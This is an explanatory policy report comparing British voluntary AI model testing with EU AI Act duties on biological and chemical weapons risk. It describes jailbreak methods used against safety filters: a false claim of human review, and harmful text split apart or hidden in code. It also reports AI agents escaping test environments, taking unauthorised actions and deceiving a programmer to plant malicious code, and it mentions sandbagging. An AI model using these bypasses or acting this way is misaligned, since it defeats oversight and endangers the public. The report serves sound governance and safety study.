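# British voluntary testing and European legal obligations for AI-enabled biological and chemical risk

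## The risk and the two regimes

Governments and AI companies worry that advanced AI models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Britain and the European Union try to prevent this in different ways. In Britain, a government body called the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models with their developers' consent. In the EU, developers have legal duties under the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission can fine those that do not comply. Officials in both places often group the danger with radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

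These models are mostly what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### What a model could add

The worry about general-purpose models is that their breadth could help someone make weapons, though nobody builds them for that purpose. Developers train these models on a lot of published science, so a model can explain a technical paper to someone who couldn't understand it alone and then answer follow-up questions, which a library cannot do. It can also help a person plan a long project by explaining what to learn first, which steps depend on others, and where similar efforts tend to go wrong. When an experiment fails, a beginner can describe it to the model and get a list of likely causes. This kind of help may matter most, because much of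 what a competent laboratory scientist knows is never published.

Honest scientists want the same help from AI that an attacker would, so nobody proposes removing biological knowledge from every model. The British Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* credits AI with faster research and better vaccines, but also warns that it "could lower barriers to harmful activity".

Advice is only part of making a weapon. Someone still has to work by hand with living organisms or dangerous chemicals, a skill people learn slowly through practice and supervision. They also need premises, equipment and starting materials, and governments control some of those materials. A small success in the laboratory is still far from a weapon that could hurt many people, and the person attempting it may well be the first one hurt. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when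 it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, there is no record of anyone falling ill. The sect did overcome these barriers with the nerve agent sarin, which it made and used to kill people in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Researchers have to measure how far a model lowers those barriers. This is easy to muddle because "dangerous" can refer to several different properties of a model. A harmless example helps to separate them.

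Suppose a developer decided that its model must never help anyone bake croissants. The model's capability is what it could do with nothing holding it back, such as explaining how to fold butter into dough and working out why a batch came out flat. A capability evaluation tests this. The developer might add safeguards, such as training the model to decline these requests or filtering recipes from its output. Uplift is how much better people bake with the model than with the resources they would have had anyway. To measure it, a researcher would give two groups of novices access to the internet, give one group the model as well, and compare the croissants each group bakes.

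Tests of a model's knowledge, the uplift it gives users and its safeguards can produce different results. A model with expert knowledge of biology or chemistry might give almost no uplift if good instructions are already online and the difficulty is in the practical work. A less knowledgeable model might give substantial uplift to people who would otherwise have given up after early failures. When a model refuses a tester's request for dangerous instructions, the tester learns something about its safeguards but almost nothing about its capability.

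AISI's staff have got AI systems to produce instructions for chemical and biological weapons, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. That is good evidence that the safeguards failed, but it doesn't show that the instructions were correct or that a novice could have followed them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists tests of what models could contribute to biological or chemical science separately from tests of safeguards. It acknowledges that the safeguards of the time could not stop a determined person, and warns that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do.

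Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. If testers find a problem at that stage, the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. After release, a developer can patch a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Britain: a state laboratory without powers

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months recruiting its first staff. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street earlier in 2023, and later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. He announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to his technology secretary's letter to the House of Lords (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute launched on 2 November,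 and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented it as a permanent version of the Taskforce. Landi (2023) reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says* that Sunak confirmed a deal the same day for the institute to test models before release.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two reasons in its founding paper for the state to test AI models. The first was that most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, with no common standard, and neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. The second was that some tests bear on national security and need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. This second reason is especially strong for weapons, because a company may have no proper way to find out whether its model's answer about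 a pathogen is dangerously accurate.

The department said the institute "is not a regulator". Companies would share information with it voluntarily, and it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons first among the risks, ahead of cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but the 2023 plan had included tests for bias and the 2025 announcement ruled bias out as a focus. The renaming changed little for chemical and biological risk, which stayed on the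 institute's list.

In July 2026 the government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government, as set out in the government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a body of its kind. According to its website, it receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. The Indian Express put the workforce at roughly 100 and total government backing at £360 million. The funding figures are compatible if the larger one covers five or six years. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, according to the same report.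 Pay is a weak point for AISI. Its salaries outside the senior leadership stop at £145,000, and some of its researchers turned down packages worth millions from AI companies.

In October 2026 ministers promised an additional £120 million for AISI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and £100 million for a separate organisation, the new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks early and speed up vaccines and treatments, with OpenAI and Anthropic contributing up to £200 million, largely in computing, credits and access to their models. The lab adds to Britain's defences against a biological attack, while testing whether a new chatbot could assist one remains AISI's job.

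None of this has given AISI any power over developers. In a speech the same month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, but he had no law with which to stop them. He also said the government would legislate where necessary. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, criticised the plans for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

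### The European Union: duties first, enforcement later

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

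Those general duties do little about weapons. The duties that address them more directly apply to systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models that the Act treats as among the most capable. Developers of these models must also address risks of large-scale harm, which the Commission says include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

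A duty to deal with a risk leaves open how a developer should do it. In July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began, the EU therefore published a Code of Practice, which developers may follow to show that they meet the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic-risk models. A developer that follows the chapter sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, a Model Report describing how it assessed and reduced a model's risks. (The Commission has another voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content, which has nothing to do with weapons.)

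For the first year the duties applied, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. It gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had come into force a few days earlier. Many people describe it as a postponement of the AI Act, and it postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sifts job applicants or scores borrowers, but it did not delay the power to fine general-purpose model developers.

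The AI Office can now require documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for using these powers has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third of the number of technical staff AISI reports having.

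The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in these dealings and had found the Office "very cooperative" until then. He says the Office expects each developer to have signed the Code or found another way to meet the same requirements.

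It is unclear whether the Act covers incidents during pre-deployment testing. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, during an internal test, broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins of its own. The Commission asked both companies for details. *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Hardwareluxx's German report on those requests, says that the Act in principle exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and that specialists therefore doubt it covers the incidents. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escapes and the effects reach the EU market. Some press accounts, including Stan's, say that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is too confident given this dispute. When Hardwareluxx reported, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no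 penalty.

### The regimes side by side

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreements between AISI and developers; no statute obliges a developer to take part | The AI Act, which binds developers that offer models in the EU; the Code of Practice is optional |
| Who tests | Government staff at AISI | Chiefly the developer; the AI Office may run its own evaluations |
| Who sees the results | AISI, the developer and some government agencies; the public sees what AISI publishes | The developer and the AI Office, which can demand further documents |
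| What happens if a developer refuses | AISI goes without access; the developer pays no penalty | Orders to correct, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and restrictions on sale |

The European duties are binding, but developers do most of the testing themselves. The Code, which contains the practical detail, is optional, and a developer that declines to sign it breaks no law as long as it meets its duties another way. British testing is voluntary, and a developer can refuse AISI without penalty. However, civil servants carry out the tests and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that a company may lack. A developer that lets AISI in therefore faces a more independent examination than it would by filing a report in Brussels.

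It is harder to establish how deep that examination goes. The Indian Express reported that researchers at the AI Security Institute receive no information about how companies train their leading models, and that the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. The institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches. The terms may differ between companies, but outsiders cannot easily check. The secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed public account of how a model helps with a pathogen would be hazardous.

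The British government no longer sounds content with the present arrangement. On 30 November 2026 Burnham cited a letter in which AISI told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He wants an international agreement in 2027 to include independent verification of AI development among its principles. People who agree about the danger differ on whether governments should seek verification by consent or require it by law.

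They disagree about whether officials learn more about a model's chemical and biological capabilities by testing it themselves at the developer's invitation or by requiring the developer to test it and report. They also disagree about access, because a company that can invite testers in can also shut them out, and a legal right to inspect is of little use if it begins only at release. They differ too on whether either arrangement makes developers do anything they would not have done anyway. Some would combine the two and make government testing compulsory. All of them have to account for models that anyone can download and alter, and for specialised biological models, which may escape both regimes.

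## The case for voluntary testing by a government institute

Supporters of the British arrangement think AISI learns more by working with developers than it could by giving them orders. Judging that claim requires examining what developers let AISI see and what happens to its findings.

### How the testing works

The UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of them legally binding. Google DeepMind made the firmest promise about access. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which lasts 36 months, gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. Anthropic agreed in the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) to continue its research with AISI on AI capabilities and security risks. The *Memorandum of Understanding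 between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is vaguer and lists things the partnership "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information.

The memoranda omit the terms an outsider would most want to see: how long before a release AISI should receive a model, and whether AISI may publish a finding the company dislikes. AISI referred to "long-standing arrangements" to test major developers' models in a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, but the government has not published those arrangements.

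Some of AISI's partnerships are mainly about research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a second agreement with the company, made in December 2025, under which the two share data and write papers together. Their first topics were how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy, neither of which has much to do with weapons. Microsoft became a partner in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but does not mention early access to Microsoft's models.

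Because the AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot test everything, it concentrated in its first year on models likely to match or beat the best then available. It suggested using the computing power that went into training a model as a rough guide for choosing them. AISI acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that this approach could miss other systems that pose a risk.

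The fullest public description of what AISI gets to see comes from the companies. In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers its internal guidance on biological misuse, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and "helpful-only" versions of its models. It had removed certain guardrails from these versions so that refusals would not interfere with measuring capability.

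OpenAI let AISI's testers read the reasoning of the separate models that monitor conversations for misuse, so they could see why a monitor had flagged an attempt. A real attacker sees only whether the attempt worked. OpenAI also switched off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans abusive accounts, so that the testers could examine one part of its defences at a time.

Anthropic took a similar approach. It protects its models with filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect attempts to get around its rules. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave British and American government testers several early versions of these filters, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then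 refine it against stronger and stronger defences. They could also see the score the filter gave each attempt, so they could tell whether they were getting closer.

At both companies the testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. The Indian Express described four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked in various ways, but eventually complied after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts.

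Testers could get past an early version of Anthropic's filter simply by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. Other attacks took more work, such as breaking up a harmful text and scattering the pieces through a longer, innocent-looking one. Anthropic describes the British and American findings together, so its account doesn't show which government found which weakness.

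AISI reports what it finds to the developer privately, and the developer tries to fix it. Xander Davies, who leads the team that carries out these simulated attacks, told The New York Times that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and AISI attacked them again. In one case AISI found settings that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering an alarm, and OpenAI corrected them. When testers found a jailbreak that hid harmful conversations in code, Anthropic redesigned that part of its defences because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

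OpenAI reports that by the end of this work, AISI thought the company's full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak was still possible, but it took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account first. Both companies have an obvious interest in describing the work as a success. AISI welcomed their accounts and referred readers to them in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

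The public learns much less than the developer. In January 2026, an MP or peer asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such things, citing commercial and security sensitivities, and added that AISI aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

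The AI Security Institute publishes a great deal, including tools and research papers. But as of late October 2026, the recent entries in its publications list that named a particular model were about that model's hacking skills or its tendency to misbehave. The institute's two chemical and biological posts that month covered specialised biological software and ways of limiting what biological models learn. The list had no comparable report on how much a named, recent chatbot could help with a biological or chemical weapon.

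### Why supporters prefer consent

In a parliamentary reply recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said AISI has early access because developers respect it. In February 2026 Narayan told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, that this access was "unparalleled globally". He saw no reason to think changing AISI's design would improve it, but promised to keep the question under review. By August, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he was saying that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every advanced model from the major Western companies.

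A company might be more open with AISI than with a regulator, because showing a regulator its weakest safeguard may provide evidence for a fine, and AISI cannot fine anyone. Some of the help that developers give AISI would also be hard to require by law. A statute can oblige a company to hand over a model, but OpenAI's staff were building special versions for AISI in response to its latest findings, which takes some enthusiasm from the staff.

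This is the best argument for consent, but nobody has tested it properly. The companies had their own reasons to cooperate, since they didn't want their products implicated in an attack and AISI was offering them skilled testers. Britain has never had a compulsory tester to compare with AISI, so it is unclear how much less the same companies would have shared with one.

AISI's supporters also point to the state's secret knowledge of weapons, which was one of the government's original reasons for setting up the institute. An expert who has studied past weapons programmes might recognise that a model's confident answer about a difficult step in making a nerve agent is wrong, or that it is right and appears in no public source. AISI works with the national security community and government experts, as Narayan confirmed in another answer carried by Parallel Parliament, and its former interim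 director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Anthropic says that governments bring "deep expertise" in analysing intelligence and working out how attackers might operate. Outsiders cannot find out how much secret knowledge of biology or chemistry goes into the tests.

Speed is another argument for voluntary testing. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that she loses sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with governments. Narayan told the human rights committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit what is coming. AISI's early history supports them. It began testing models before their release within about three months of its launch, whereas the European Commission waited two years for its power to fine model developers.

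AISI can also change its methods without a change in the law. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Some of its tests went wrong that summer, and by the start of October it had tightened security around its testing.

This work requires people who understand the models, and governments usually struggle to hire them. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers within about six months of its launch, despite its limits on pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count this recruitment among AISI's main achievements, along with the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found before release. Narayan suggested that the new name and its emphasis on security had helped to attract certain kinds of specialist.

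The £120 million that ministers added to AISI's funding in October 2026, almost two years of its current budget, should help it keep them. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the announcement as part of a wider strategy of setting up new bodies outside existing departments to study and use AI. According to Reid, Britain hopes to act as an "honest broker" and to distinguish itself from the EU, which has regulated AI heavily.

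Most of these arguments apply equally to compulsory testing. Government chemists would know the same secrets, and AISI could hire the same researchers. Parliament could require developers to submit their models and still let AISI choose the tests, so a law need not slow AISI down much once it had passed. Rishi Sunak's argument that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" supports independent testing but gives little reason to let companies decline it. The case for voluntary testing therefore depends mostly on trust, and on whether developers would be less open if they had no choice.

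Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). So he, too, hasn't treated consent to testing as a matter of principle.

### Dependence on goodwill

AISI depends on companies continuing to give it access to their models. If it embarrasses a developer, that developer can provide the next model later, with less documentation, or not at all. This could influence AISI without anyone making a threat. Its managers might choose gentler wording, or decide that an awkward result needs another month of checking, by which time the model is on sale.

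Outsiders would find this hard to detect. AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece otherwise positive about the institute. The article also reports that many of them privately worry about the safety of new models and want the government to intervene more. The public account of AISI's biological work with OpenAI is another concern because OpenAI wrote it, and even AISI's favourable opinion of the improved safeguards appears there in OpenAI's words.

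AISI's defenders can reply that it has published unfavourable findings about developers' models. It told The New York Times that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was more likely than the company's earlier models to attack outside software without permission during simulations.

AISI has also published its own failures. In July 2026, during AISI hacking tests run with internet access and without the developers' filters, some AI agents went beyond their instructions. eWeek reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. AISI disclosed this although it reflected badly on itself and on two of the companies it depends on.

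These examples show that AISI is willing to criticise developers in public, at least about hacking. They are less reassuring about weapons, where AISI has good reasons for secrecy that would also hide a finding it had softened. They also don't show whether AISI loses access to models when it criticises their developers. In October 2026 Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from every organisation outside the United States, including AISI, though reports at the time pointed to White House pressure rather than anything AISI had published.

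Parliament could examine in private what AISI cannot publish, but it would need AISI's cooperation. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July and heard nothing definite until September. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away. The committee was studying AI and jobs, so the delay did not keep information about weapons from MPs, but an institute that keeps so much from the public ought to answer Parliament faster.

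### Closeness to the industry

Other critics worry more about how closely the government and the AI companies are now connected than about AISI's need for access. The memoranda that mention AISI's work are also agreements to do business together, or at least to explore it. Google DeepMind's covers possible versions of its Gemini model for government departments and English schools. According to a government answer of March 2026 on Parallel Parliament, Anthropic is developing an assistant for the government's main website and OpenAI is working with the Ministry of Justice. Under the memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signing gives the company no advantage in later competitions for public contracts. Even so, a government that relies on a company's products has an extra reason to avoid a quarrel with it.

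The new AI Biosecurity Lab strengthens these ties, since OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million, twice the state's own contribution. According to the government's description of the lab, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will supply models and expertise.

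Such credits probably cost a company less than their stated value, and they encourage the lab's scientists to build their work around that company's products. But the lab needs the best models, and very few companies make them. The lab will have a scientific advisory committee, and ministers hope to bring in philanthropic money too. AISI remains responsible for testing the donors' chatbots, so the gifts create no direct conflict of interest for its testers.

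Matt Clifford's career has attracted more criticism. He was the prime minister's representative for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and gave evidence in that role to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which appears in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He later became the prime minister's AI adviser and now leads international affairs at Anthropic. When he took the Anthropic job, he planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI.

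Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the same committee, told Narayan in September 2026 that this "creates a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how ministers would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. The following month, Clifford praised the new lab on Anthropic's behalf.

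Sunak has also become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official committee that vets former ministers' jobs found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office with the post in mind, according to its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic rather than the whole industry.

Defenders of AISI can say that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies, so any competent tester will employ people who have worked for them. Some of AISI's staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Taxpayers fund their salaries, which gives AISI some independence. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic, but it is hard to argue that he is motivated by money, because he sold his stake after joining AISI and before the company's value rose from about $4 billion to a possible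 $900 billion.

There is no public evidence that any of these connections has changed an AISI test result. They matter more for the ministers above AISI. Narayan is responsible for the institute and helped to launch the lab. If he ever has to decide whether to make testing compulsory, his decision will affect the two companies that promised up to two-thirds of the lab's initial support.

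## The case for legal duties on developers

Supporters of the European approach think a developer should have to check its most capable models for weapons risk, whether or not it wants to. The AI Act makes this a legal duty but states it only briefly. The Code of Practice fills in the detail but leaves many of the important decisions to developers.

### What the Act requires

The duties that concern weapons apply only to systemic-risk models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the time. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

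Because comparing models takes time, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the duties apply in the meantime. According to the Commission's answers to developers' questions, good safeguards generally don't remove a model from this category, so the duties still cover a model that has expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens but refuses to discuss them.

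The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how much biology it knows. The European Commission can consider tests of capability, the number of users and access to tools when deciding whether to designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that recital 110, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, gives lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons as an example of such risk.

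*Article 55* of the Act sets out four duties for developers of these models. (The copy cited here is hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.) Developers must test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its computers from attack. The article doesn't mention biology or specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

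To enforce these duties, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a danger, even if it doesn't suspect the developer of a breach. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model through an API (the connection that lets outside software use a model) or other technical means, including source code. The request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

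Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell a developer to comply with the Act's general duties (such as those on documentation and copyright), to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". So if the Office suspects that a model could help someone make a toxin, it has to evaluate the model before it can order better safeguards. The Office may talk to the developer before ordering anything, and the developer can offer its own remedy in those talks.

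*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, refuses access for an evaluation, ignores an order, or supplies incomplete or misleading information. The Commission could therefore fine a company for a misleading answer about its biology tests even if the model turned out to be harmless. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

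### One model's path through the Code

The Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text and a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting for the Commission. One of these experts, vice-chair Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up AISI while he was an adviser in the British government, and another vice-chair, Alexander Zacherl, had worked at AISI.

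Suppose a company trains a new model called Linden that is unusually good at biology. Linden can read a laboratory notebook, spot the mistake in an experiment and suggest a fix. The company has signed the Code and wants to release Linden in the EU.

The developer starts by writing a Framework that explains how it manages systemic risks. It must finish the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release, then show the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

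The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category covers both attacks and accidents. It includes the risk that a model makes a weapon significantly easier for a malicious person to obtain, or significantly increases the damage such a person could do.

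The company then writes scenarios in which Linden contributes to that kind of harm, choosing how many to write and how detailed to make them. One might involve a beginner working alone in a rented room, another a trained biologist who uses Linden to save months of work. The company's tests have to match the skill of the attackers in its scenarios, so if it imagines only unskilled attackers, it can test less rigorously.

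Next the company defines levels of danger, which the Code calls risk tiers. The Code requires tiers for CBRN but makes them optional for some other risks. They must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must describe abilities Linden does not yet have. The company might set its lowest tier at explaining published methods clearly, a middle tier at helping beginners complete laboratory work they would otherwise fail at, and the highest at helping experts do something new.

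The Code doesn't say where those lines should go, so two companies could draw them differently and reach different conclusions about the same model. Each company also outlines the safeguards that each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. This estimate, which can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, could give the AI Office early warning of a dangerous model, although the company chooses the assumptions behind it.

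During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen. Before release, the Code requires it to test Linden thoroughly. A model can seem less capable than it is because a tester asks bad questions, gives it no tools or runs into refusals. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The company must therefore work hard to draw out what Linden can do, for example by improving the prompts, adding tools and training the model further. Its testers need relevant expertise and suitable access, which may include a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks.

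The company still chooses the tests. The Code's examples range from question sets to human uplift studies, and they include stand-in tests for topics that involve classified material. A question set might show that Linden knows more virology than most graduates, but not whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. The Code doesn't require an uplift study, but it does require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", so a developer that relied on question sets alone would need to justify that choice.

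The company must also bring in external evaluators, who must be financially independent of it and outside its control. It can skip this step if Linden is no more dangerous than an earlier model that counts as safe. Linden would need to score no higher on the relevant tests, apart from minor increases, and open up no materially different route to harm. The earlier model can be one that was on the market before the chapter came out, even if nobody assessed it under the Code, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Linden wouldn't qualify, because it is better at biology than its predecessors. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, suggests that few new models will qualify, because companies want each release to differ from the last. External testing may therefore become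 the norm.

The company can also go without external evaluators if it looked early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. This exception could well matter in biology, where an evaluator has to understand both dangerous organisms and AI testing and keep sensitive findings secure. A company that relies on the exception must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company that finds a qualified evaluator makes the choice itself and explains that choice to the AI Office.

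If the tests put Linden in the middle tier, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It uses the criteria it wrote earlier and leaves a margin in case its testers missed something or users get around the safeguards. No official has to approve this decision, which is the most important in the process. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it and assess Linden again before release.

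The company also chooses its safeguards. It might filter questions about dangerous pathogens, train Linden to refuse them, and offer a less restricted version to vetted scientists. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaking. The company must also protect Linden from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. It must plan at least for disloyal staff and for a team comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. It judges whether to expect more capable attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service.

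By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report on Linden. In it, the company must justify its decision that the risk is acceptable and say what would undermine that justification. It must also report its test results, compare the danger from Linden with and without safeguards, and attach any external evaluators' reports that confidentiality allows it to share. For each relevant test, it must supply at least five random examples of what testers asked and what Linden answered, and more if the Office requests them. A biologist at the Office could then check whether answers the company marked as harmless really were. The company may black out only what national security law requires it to, but for an American developer that could include some of the most important findings about weapons.

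The Code requires developers to have written the report by release, but they need only submit it "by the time they place a model on the market". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives an earlier deadline, saying that developers must submit it before release. If the Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, it can allow another 15 business days for the full version, provided a shorter one arrives promptly. The public may get a summary, but only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

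After release, the company must give a suitable number of external evaluators free access to Linden, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company sets the criteria for choosing them. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the danger, which is quite likely with biology. It must also update the Model Report when something important changes, and usually every six months while Linden is among its most capable models.

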